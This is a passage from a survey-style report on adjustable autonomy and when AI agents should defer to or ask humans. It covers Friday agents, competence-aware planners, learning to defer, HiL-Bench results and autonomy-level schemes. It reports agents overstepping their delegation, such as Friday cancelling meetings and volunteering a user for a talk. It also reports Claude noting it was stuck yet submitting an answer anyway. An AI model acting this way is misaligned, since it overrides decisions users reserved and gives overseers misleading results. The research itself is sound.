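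Rules set in advance don't necessarily solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote stopped fewer unauthorised actions than either approving each action or having a model review them, and a human had explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions that occurred. They also describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end. This preference doesn't show that intermediate confirmation is more accurate, but choosing when to ask gives designers an alternative to asking about everything.

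If routine requests do make people less careful, Friday's reward function left out some of the harm they do. It included the interruption but not the effect on the user's next answer. Suppose a dangerous command would do 100 units of harm, and 50 routine requests reduce the user's chance of catching it from 17% to 5%. The expected loss rises by 12 units, or 0.24 for each routine request. An agent that included this loss would ask fewer trivial questions, even if its user never complained about them.

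## How an agent can learn when to ask

All the strategies described so far need estimates of how good each party's decision would be and how soon the user will answer. Scerri and colleagues used their own rough values. An agent can instead estimate both from a record of its questions and the answers. But that record will consist mostly of routine decisions, so the estimates will be poor for rare ones, where a mistake may do the most harm.

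### Estimating reply times and decision quality

An agent that estimates a user's reply time by averaging her past replies will underestimate it if the agent sometimes takes control back before she answers, because the average leaves out her slow replies. The slow replier in the earlier example takes 60 minutes on average, but an agent that always takes control back after 25.9 minutes records only the replies that come sooner, which average about 12 minutes. If it used that figure, it would start waiting up to 42 minutes, and the value of its strategy would fall from 3.79 to about 2.1, compared with 1.90 for deciding at once.

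To avoid this error, the agent has to count the unanswered questions too. If reply times are memoryless, it should estimate the average reply time by dividing the total time spent waiting by the number of replies. Twenty questions to this user would bring about seven replies in 420 minutes of waiting, which gives the correct average of 60 minutes. With few questions, though, the agent learns little even from the right formula. Three unanswered questions, after a total of 78 minutes of waiting, are still compatible with an average reply time as short as 26 minutes.

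Before each question, the agent can record what it would have decided, then compare that with the user's answer to estimate the quality of its own decisions. This measures agreement rather than correctness, since the user's answers, like the fire commander's, can be wrong. If the two agree in 100 cases out of 100, the agent can be 95% confident that they would disagree less than 3% of the time. If they agree in three out of three, the rate of disagreement could be as high as 63% at the same level of confidence. The agent could pool rare cases with common ones to get more data, but it might then over-generalise, as Friday's decision trees did.

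Both estimates are hard to make in the following invented case. An agent manages storage for a research group whose disks are full, and five people can't start an experiment until it frees some space. It could permanently delete a folder of old measurements, but only its user knows whether anyone still needs them. Such a decision comes up about once a year, and she answers one question in ten within an hour. Freeing the space is worth 10 to the team, deleting data that somebody needs loses 200, and calling off the experiment for the day is worth 0.

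Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody needs the folder.

- Delete it without asking: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11
- Ask, wait an hour, then call off the experiment: 0.1 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.9, minus the wait cost

Asking is worthwhile only if the five people lose less than 0.9 in total by waiting. Deleting the folder without asking is better than calling off the experiment only if the chance that somebody needs the folder is below about 4.8%. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance is that low, the agent would need to make 62 such decisions without an error, which would take 62 years.

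### Competence-aware systems

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that learns from a human supervisor how much autonomy to use for each action. The planner uses a form of MDP to minimise the cost of reaching a goal, such as delivering a parcel. Each entry in its policy gives an action and a level of autonomy.

| Level | What the human does | Feedback to the agent |
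|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None |
| Verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | An override, or nothing |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | Normally none |

At first the agent can't predict the human's responses, so it may give every possible signal the same probability. Each response then becomes a labelled example of the state, the action, the level of autonomy and the signal. The agent re-estimates the probabilities from these examples and recomputes its policy. In the simplest version, the agent starts as if it had already seen one approval and one refusal. After eight real approvals and two real refusals, it estimates a 9/12, or 75%, chance of approval.

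The policy compares the levels by their expected cost. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022) simulated a self-driving car for which manual driving has a cost of 10 to the human, supervising the car has a cost of 1, and an override adds 10. Leaving aside the cost of the manoeuvre, supervision has a lower expected cost than manual driving as long as the chance of an override is below 90%. If a level the agent may not yet use appears to have an even lower expected cost, the agent must get permission before trying it, a rule the researchers call gated exploration.

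Competence can be defined as the most efficient level of autonomy for an agent, given perfect knowledge of how the human would respond. By this definition, a capable robot with a distrustful supervisor has low competence. The agent learns whether the supervisor will let it act, which is a good guide to the quality of its decisions only if the supervisor judges its abilities correctly.

In the first experiments, a simulated robot crossed roads and opened doors to make deliveries on a campus. On a single repeated route, it requested approval for 46% of its actions in the first episode. In the 150th, it requested none and performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised. It needed about 275 responses to find the most efficient level of autonomy in nearly every state it could still reach, and about 375 when the routes were random. A robot that gets feedback many times a day could collect that many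 quickly, but a proxy like Friday would need months.

The feedback in these experiments came from simulated humans. When the human was consistent only 80% of the time, the simulated car needed roughly twice as much feedback as it did at 90% or 100%. Real people can also seem inconsistent because they notice things the agent doesn't. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, give the example of a robot that gets approval at half of the closed doors it meets. If it adds the size of the door to its state, it may find that the human always approves light doors and never heavy ones. Their method treats unpredictable feedback as a sign of a missing feature and searches for one among the features the robot can already sense. The method might have helped the second user in the March 2000 trial, whose choices the decision trees failed to predict, but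 only if Friday could sense what those choices depended on.

Some data from a real prototype car suggest that this is difficult. The overrides of its two safety drivers correlated with different features, and only two of the 66 correlations were stronger than 0.4. (The text of the 2022 paper puts them all below that, but its table shows the two exceptions.)

Basich and colleagues prove that the agent will eventually find the right level for every combination of state and action, provided that none is "starved" of feedback. In the first experiments, the robot on the repeated route never found the right level for about 10% of all states, because it had stopped visiting them. The decision to delete the folder is starved too, because it arises once a year and the user seldom answers.

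A cautious designer would start that decision at the verified level, and gated exploration would then stop the agent from deleting the folder without permission. But Basich and colleagues assume that a request for approval always gets a response, so the agent has no plan for a user who doesn't reply. It would keep waiting, as the first version of Friday did, and hold up the five people who needed its answer.

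Supervised autonomy would be more dangerous here, because the agent learns from a lack of feedback that it won't be overridden. That inference is reasonable when the user is a driver with her hands near the wheel. But if the user is away from her desk, the agent would take her absence as evidence that it can act alone.

The researchers acknowledge that responses can take time, but leave it to other work to address how control is transferred. A designer can include the wait for a remote operator in the cost of an autonomy level, but the agent doesn't learn the cost of waiting.

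### Learning to defer

Learning to defer starts from a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, for example medical scans into healthy and diseased. Training also produces a rejector, which passes chosen cases to a human expert. For a case x with correct answer y, let h(x) be the classifier's answer and m the expert's, and let r(x) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. In its simplest form, the loss for one case is

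L = (1 − r(x)) × [h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × [m ≠ y]

where each square bracket is 1 if the answer inside it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training tries to minimise the average loss over past cases, so the system should defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier.

This differs from deferring whenever the classifier is unsure, a method called rejection learning. Suppose that three kinds of case are equally common.

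| Kind of case | Classifier right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% |
| B | 70% | 95% |
| C | 60% | 55% |

Rejection learning would hand over C first, which lowers overall accuracy from 73% to 72%. Learning to defer hands over only B, which raises accuracy to 82%. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues compared the two methods with three types of decision-maker. Learning to defer was more accurate at each rate of deferral, and its best models did better than either the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier alone.

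The loss jumps between 0 and 1, so the usual training methods can't minimise it directly. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) replaces it with a smooth loss that generalises cross-entropy, a standard loss for training classifiers. The new loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it also minimises the original loss. The method needs only samples of the expert's decisions, so it can learn where the expert is reliable without a model of how the expert makes them.

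The original loss assumes that the expert is always available, because it counts her answer whenever the system defers. It also has no term for the time she takes. If she answers with probability a and the classifier decides otherwise, the second bracket should become

a × [m ≠ y] + (1 − a) × [h(x) ≠ y]

plus the harm from waiting. With a = 0.1, deferring a case of kind B raises the chance of a correct answer only from 70% to 72.5%, and even a small wait cost could outweigh that.

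*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later research on related problems, such as missing expert annotations, controlling workload and experts who vary. But a missing annotation is a gap in the training data, which is a different problem from a user who doesn't respond when a decision is due.

Learning to defer is hard to apply to the storage case, even if the user does answer. The simplest loss function counts a wrong deletion the same as any other error. A designer can give wrong deletions 200 times the weight, but this has no effect unless the training data include a case where deletion would be wrong. Even then, the data may lack the user's decision, because she seldom answers.

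### Language-model agents that can ask

An agent based on a language model can ask a question in ordinary words at any point during a task. Researchers test whether it asks at the right times by removing a necessary fact from the task and letting a simulated user supply that fact if asked.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 such tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each contains three to five blockers, which are gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that the agent can't resolve alone. One task, for example, is to count "quick pit stops", but it doesn't specify how short a quick stop is. A second language model plays the human. It supplies the missing fact if the agent's question targets a blocker, and otherwise answers "irrelevant question".

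In the table, success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts. A missed blocker is one the agent never properly asked about, and a needless question is one that matched no blocker.

| Tasks and model | Success with all the facts | Success when it must ask | Blockers missed | Questions that were needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 86% | 45% |
| Queries: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 77% | 46% |
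| Queries: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| Queries: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 39% | 46% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 77% | 44% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 73% | 48% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 64% | 53% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 65% | 74% |

Success fell by more than 50 percentage points for every model on both kinds of task. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because an agent passes only if it resolves every blocker. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four only 13% of the time. The share of missed blockers is therefore a better measure of judgement, and it is still high. Some of the questions counted as needless may have been sensible, since the simulated human rejects anything that isn't on its list.

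An agent can't solve the problem by asking everything at the start. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could examine the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. Claude also didn't always ask a useful question when it noticed a gap. In 45% of one class of its failures, it noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

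Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that asked about a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a further reward based on the share of blockers it had found. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the trained model missed fewer blockers and solved more tasks, and a smaller share of its questions were needless. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model learned something general about missing information.

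Ignoring the final reward, a question is worth asking under this scheme if it has more than a 25% chance of hitting a blocker, which is Horvitz's threshold p* with b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. But the threshold is the same whether the missing fact determines what colour a button is or whether a folder is deleted.

Agents can also ask too late, or not at all. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions for each of three models on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the run, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. If a task includes an irreversible step, the agent may already have taken it by then.

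Those sessions can't show how often the models would have asked needlessly, because every task lacked something. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a test with both vague and clear instructions. Its trained agent asked questions in response to 85.6% of the vague ones, and it chose correctly between asking and answering in about 84% of all cases. Both figures matter because some of the other methods compared asked about equally often but differed substantially in how often they were right to ask.

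*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on software tasks often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. Its trained model matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by favouring questions that were relevant and that the user could probably answer. This method accounts for whether the user knows the answer, which is one part of response probability, but not for whether she is there to give it.

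*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) comes closest to the strategy model's idea of decision quality. A solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision. In the storage case, the question about the folder would score very highly because the answer distinguishes a gain of 10 from a loss of 200.

An agent trained in this way might well ask about the folder, but the training doesn't prepare it for getting no reply. The simulated human in *HiL-Bench* answers every question immediately, so waiting never does any harm. If the storage agent got no reply and behaved as Claude did in the runs where it was stuck and submitted anyway, it might delete the folder.

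*When Should AI Agents Ask?* includes a human who is available only some of the time. Across 864 simulated sets of tasks, its policy for coordinating several agents' questions had an average loss 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask. The agents don't learn how likely the human is to be available, because the model takes that probability as known, along with the harm from each period of delay. It also assumes that the human's answers are correct.

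The agents do learn whether it is worth searching the records further. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two. In the storage case, a search might find a recent paper that uses the old measurements, which would settle the matter without asking the user.

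### What the agent never learns about its teammates

The approaches learn different parts of the strategy model.

| Quantity | Competence-aware systems | Learning to defer | *HiL-Bench* training | *When Should AI Agents Ask?* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's decision | Learned indirectly, from approvals and overrides | Learned | Learned in part, as noticing missing facts | Assumed correct once it has the fact |
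| Quality of the human's decision | Assumed sound | Learned | Assumed perfect | Assumed perfect |
| Response probability | Assumed certain for approvals | Assumed certain | Assumed certain | Given |
| Wait cost | Can be added by the designer | Left out | Left out | Given for each task |
| Coordination change | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |

No approach in the table learns how much a delay disrupts the user's teammates, because approvals, overrides and answers all come from the person who supervises or advises the agent. The five people waiting for disk space supply no training examples, just as the colleagues of Friday's users never filled in a dialog box. The agent could ask teammates afterwards how much a delay had disrupted them, but those questions would interrupt them too, and rare delays would again produce few examples.

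None of the approaches lets an agent learn when to give the user more time to answer, either. Suppose the storage agent could move the folder to rented storage for a day at a cost of 2. The experiment could start at once, for a net value of 8, and the user would have another day to answer. This is better than deleting the folder (−11) or asking and waiting (at most 0.9). The agent wouldn't need 62 years of experience to learn this, but a designer would have to give it that action in advance.

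## Autonomy as delegation and as interdependence

Suppose the storage agent's user asked it only to warn her when the disks were full, but it moved the folder to rented storage and the experiment started on time. The agent chose correctly under the strategy model, because no other action was worth as much to the team, but the user may still object that she never gave it the job of moving files.

Her objection doesn't fit easily into a theory that treats autonomy as control over one decision, but it is central to the account that Rino Falcone and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked at a research institute in Rome, developed. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a paper from the 1999 Stanford symposium, they treat an agent's autonomy as relative to the task somebody has delegated to it.

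### What the user delegated

In their terms, a client delegates a task to a contractor by making the contractor's action part of the client's own plan. A closed task, such as "order a turkey sandwich at noon", specifies every step, while an open task, such as "get me some lunch", lets the contractor choose the steps. "Postpone the meeting if necessary" is open in another way, because the contractor decides whether to act at all. Clients often have to delegate openly because the right steps may depend on facts that only the contractor will have when it is time to act.

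A contractor has more autonomy when the client specifies less of the task, leaves it more decisions, or gives up more of the checks on whether the task succeeded. The client can do those checks herself, leave them to the contractor or a third agent, or skip them. If a user stops checking which meetings her Friday has moved, Friday gains autonomy on this account, although it makes the same decisions as before. In the strategy model nothing has changed, because the same party still has authority over each decision.

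Falcone and Castelfranchi also classify help by how far the contractor departs from the task. In an invented example, a user asks Friday to tell her colleagues that she will be ten minutes late, so that they don't waste time waiting for her.

| Type of help | What the contractor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Does exactly what the client delegated | Tells them that she will be ten minutes late |
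| Over-help | Does more, without changing the client's plan | Also sends them the figures she was going to present |
| Critical help | Achieves the same result in a different way | Starts the meeting ten minutes later |
| Critical over-help | Achieves more, in a different way | Starts it later and books the room for longer |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client overlooked, instead of completing the task | Cancels the meeting because it would make her miss a flight |

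How we classify what the real Fridays did depends on what their users had delegated. If a user had asked Friday only to get her to the meeting on time, delaying the meeting is critical help, because she still meets her colleagues, but at another time. If she had left Friday to decide how to deal with her lateness, delaying it was part of the task, so it is only literal help. Volunteering her for a talk is over-help if she expected Friday only to pass on the invitation. Cancelling the meeting is hyper-critical help if it serves some interest she had overlooked, such as a deadline that afternoon.

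Wrongly cancelling the meeting with the division director served no such interest, as far as anyone has reported. Friday had mistaken what its user wanted, and Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately exclude conflicts that come from misreading the client's intentions. Their types of conflict fit the unwanted presentation better, because in that case Friday also made a decision that its user had wanted to make himself.

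### A cost or a limit

Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most clients to welcome a contractor's initiative, but they describe three sources of conflict. The initiative may disrupt other parts of a plan that involves several agents. The client may believe that it won't achieve what the contractor expects. Or the contractor may not be entitled to take it. A contractor is entitled to do something if both sides know that the client has committed herself not to oppose it or be astonished by it.

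Expected utility can account for disruption through the wait cost and the cost of a coordination change, and for doubts about the result through decision quality. A user's entitlement to make a decision is harder to include. Suppose Friday can't reach its user and estimates a 70% chance that she would be glad to give a talk. If a welcome talk is worth 10 and an unwelcome one −10, volunteering her is worth 4 on average. If she has reserved such decisions for herself, the designer could subtract a penalty of 5 for deciding without her. Volunteering her is then worth −1, so Friday doesn't do it.

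As with noon meetings, however, a finite penalty doesn't guarantee that Friday will leave the decision to her. If a more important talk has twice as much at stake, volunteering her is worth 8 − 5 = 3, so Friday volunteers her, although she would probably care more about making that decision herself. She needs a user constraint to reserve it. Most of the considerations behind these types of help are therefore costs that Friday could have included in its calculation, while entitlement works better as a limit on the calculation. Either way, the agent has to know which decisions she reserved. The permission tree gave Friday an estimate of that, but the time-out overrode it.

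The delegation account also has a gap, since a theory about one client and one contractor can easily leave out harm to other people. In the case of the almost 50 delays, client and contractor may have had nothing to disagree about, because the harm fell on colleagues who had delegated nothing to that Friday agent. A utility function for the whole team includes those colleagues' losses.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, apply the account to changes in autonomy. Either the client or the contractor can increase or reduce the contractor's autonomy. The client does so because of a crisis of trust. The contractor does so because its confidence in itself or in the circumstances differs from the confidence the client showed when she delegated the task. Their account fits the user in the March 2000 trial who gave a proxy no autonomy after it kept guessing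 badly. It fits Friday's time-out less well, because Friday took the decision back after five minutes of silence since people were waiting, not because it had become more confident in its own judgement.

A contractor that adjusts its own autonomy needs a realistic view of its abilities. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) designed an experiment with a robot that learns how far to trust its own predictions about a user. They aimed to show that such a robot can keep the user satisfied even as its predictions get worse.

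### Shares in a decision

In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin (2002) also assess autonomy separately for each goal. They define it as the degree to which an agent decides how to pursue a goal without intervention by any other agent, human or not. A thermostat decides by itself when to turn the heating on, but not what temperature to aim for, so it is autonomous for the first goal but not the second.

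Others can influence an agent by changing its surroundings, giving it information, or taking part in decisions about its tasks. Barber and Martin say that only taking part in those decisions reduces the agent's autonomy. If a user tells Friday that her train is late, Friday still decides what to do about the meeting, whereas if she tells it to delay the meeting, she has made that decision.

Intervention can also be partial. Scerri and colleagues describe a version of this work in which a group of agents allocates votes among its members, and an agent's votes determine both its influence on a decision and its autonomy. Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, write the arrangement as (D, G, C), where D is the set of decision-makers, G the goals they are deciding about, and C the agents that must carry out the decision.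 An agent can decide alone, share the decision equally, or follow orders, and its role can differ from goal to goal. The members of D might decide by voting or negotiating.

Voting is another way to prevent repeated delays. If every attendee's Friday had one vote on moving the meeting, the others could have refused a further five minutes. Friday's MDP accounted for colleagues only through weights its designers chose. But equal votes would give a slight inconvenience the same weight as a missed flight, whereas a reward function can weight them differently.

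A vote also takes longer than a single answer. Suppose three people are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, and their reply times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. A right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one −10.

| Rule | Chance of a right decision | Value before waiting | Average wait | Value if waiting loses 0.1 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask all three and accept the first answer | 80% | 6.00 | 20 minutes | 4.00 |
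| Ask all three and wait until two agree | 89.6% | 7.92 | 69 minutes | 1.00 |

The vote produces better decisions but is worthwhile only if the team loses less than about 0.04 a minute by waiting. If five people are sitting in a meeting room, the first answer is probably the better choice. For a research presentation several days away, a vote may be worth the wait.

The strategy model can represent a vote by treating the group as one decision-maker with its own decision quality and response probability. The agent could give the group an hour to decide, then decide alone if it gets no answer. Scerri and colleagues criticised earlier research, including the work on votes, for considering only one transfer of control. This criticism applies less to Martin and Barber's agents, which can change their decision-making arrangement while they run. If communication fails, for example, agents waiting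 for orders can eventually take the initiative.

In Martin and Barber's experiments, no single arrangement was best in every situation, just as no transfer-of-control strategy is always best. Agents that changed their arrangement as conditions changed could do better than agents with a fixed or random one. But the agents all had the same abilities, resources and expertise, and those that shared a decision had an equal say, so the results give little guidance on how to divide a decision between Friday and a user who knows things that Friday doesn't. Martin and Barber also left veto power to later work, though a user might want a veto more than a vote.

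### Designing for interdependence

Jeffrey Bradshaw, who worked on the KAoS rules, and Matthew Johnson were among a group of researchers who questioned whether autonomy is something to divide up at all. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), separate two meanings of the word. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to take care of itself. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have plenty of one and little of the other, which leads to different problems:

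- With little of either, the machine is a burden. The proxy in the March 2000 trial that kept guessing wrongly and had to ask about everything is an example.
- With more self-directedness than self-sufficiency, people are trusting it too much. Friday was in this position when it cancelled meetings by itself.
- With more self-sufficiency than self-directedness, people are relying on it too little. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because a failure would have been so expensive.
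- With plenty of both, the machine may still cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what it is doing or what it will do next.

A transfer of control changes only an agent's self-directedness. The strategy model includes something like self-sufficiency, since the quality of the agent's decision measures how well it would manage alone, but the model has no term for how well people understand the agent.

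Bradshaw and colleagues object to handing over whole tasks because real work involves many functions, often simultaneous, and each may need a different division between person and machine. Automating one function also changes the others. A household robot, for example, changes the person's role to setting goals and monitoring progress. The Electric Elves similarly gave some users the new task of arriving early to stay ahead of the agent Friday.

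Handoffs make little sense when people and agents depend on each other continuously, because there is no clear moment for one. Bradshaw and colleagues mention security analysts who work with software agents to understand an attack on a computer network as it unfolds. Designers should therefore decide what each side needs from the other, including what each must be able to observe and predict, as well as who does which job.

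The essay argues its case without reporting a trial in which a team designed around interdependence outperformed one that transferred control. Bradshaw and colleagues rely partly on a 2012 report by a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The task force unanimously found definitions of levels of autonomy irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the department stop debating them. This finding is also expert judgement rather than a measured result.

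### A reply from the strategy model

The best reply is that a transfer-of-control strategy never hands over a whole task. Friday transfers one decision, whether its user will attend a meeting on time, and the user still has to walk to the room and take part. The coordination constraints also represent how team members depend on one another, and Friday can change them without transferring control to anyone.

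Scerri and colleagues also proposed extensions that would make transfers less absolute. An agent could transfer part of a decision, get a user's input without giving up control, or carry out an action jointly with the user. If an action is reversible, the agent could make the decision and let the user undo it.

The value of a reversible action can be calculated for the slow replier, who takes an hour on average to respond. Her decision was worth 10 and the agent's 2. If a right decision is worth 10 and a wrong one −10, these values mean that she is always right and the agent is right 60% of the time. The agent decides at once, sends her a message, and lets her reverse the decision within 30 minutes. She has a 39% chance of responding in time, and the decision has a 40% chance of being wrong, so she reverses it about 16% of the time. Each reversal gains 20, but changing the plans again loses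 the team 5.

1.90 + 0.157 × (20 − 5) = 4.26

Asking her first and taking control back at the best moment was worth 3.79. Acting first is better if each reversal loses the team less than about 8. Acting first would be a bad idea for an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a file with no backup.

This answers the objection that the model allows only complete transfers, but it also partly supports Bradshaw and colleagues' view. The calculation assumes that the user can tell from the message whether the decision was wrong. If the message is too vague, she may leave a bad decision in place or reverse a good one. The fire commander's flat map raised the same problem. A designer who wants reversible decisions must therefore work out what the user needs to see, which is the sort of question Bradshaw's group wanted designers to ask first.

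The two approaches also suit different work. Whether to postpone a meeting is a single decision that somebody can make at a particular time, so a strategy describes it well. When a person and a machine push on the same controls, as in the peg-in-hole test, they both make small adjustments continuously, so a list of transfers would describe very little of what happens.

### Levels for language-model agents

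Schemes of autonomy levels have returned with agents based on language models, despite the task force's advice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with the same agent and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level and user's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do |
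|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | Direct everything, and call on the agent when she wants help |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, keep some tasks, and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with her feedback | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but usually not take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Approve consequential actions and help when the agent is stuck |
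| 5. Observer | The agent | Watch, or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues ties the two together more closely because it associates higher levels of autonomy with progress in AI capability. The two scales also use the word "consultant" differently. It refers to the AI at Morris's second level, where the AI helps only when a human invokes it, and to the user at Feng's third level.

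Of the three accounts, Feng's scheme is closest to delegation. As the level of autonomy rises, the user specifies less of the task, leaves the agent more decisions, and gives up more chances to check or correct its work. Falcone and Castelfranchi used much the same measures of a contractor's autonomy. Feng's separation of autonomy from capability resembles Bradshaw's distinction between self-directedness and self-sufficiency, but Bradshaw and colleagues would reject the single scale because one number may have to cover quite different divisions of work. In Feng's example of a collaborator, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user keeps the data analysis for herself.

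*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) starts from four dimensions of authority, which could describe such a case better, but combines them into five levels as well. A single number is convenient for anyone regulating many agents. For instance, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's five levels and requires stricter governance at the higher ones.

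Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given environment. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body with evidence of how it behaves, and would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment. Such a limit would create a difficulty for an agent like Friday, which under strategy HA acts on its own if its user doesn't answer. An agent limited to Level 4 presumably couldn't take a consequential action that way. It would have to wait indefinitely for her answer or do something harmless in the meantime, such as a short delay. The levels don't specify how long an approver may take.

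*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) treats adjustable autonomy as a separate level, Level 3, at which an agent has full autonomy in some conditions and can decide when to transfer control back to a human. This level describes Friday better than a fixed user role does, but it doesn't cover what the agent should do if the human doesn't respond after the transfer.

The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning levels has a similar problem, because it partly measures self-sufficiency, or how well the agent manages without help, while the definition concerns self-directedness. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it counts as Level 5 if it succeeds often enough. Otherwise, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing user involvement until it succeeds. An agent designed to always consult people, but to go ahead when nobody answers, could therefore count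 as Level 5.

An alternative is to record how responsibility shifts during real work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes tracking which parts of a task a person assigns to an AI system, which outputs she inspects, and when she takes back control. For example, she might ask the system to reconstruct the order of events in a video, check one critical segment, and take over after finding a mistake. On this view, someone who delegates a lot but steps in promptly may be exercising better oversight than someone who delegates little and checks nothing. The proposal still needs testing on real handovers, because participants in the study that prompted it only stated how much they would delegate, without delegating anything.
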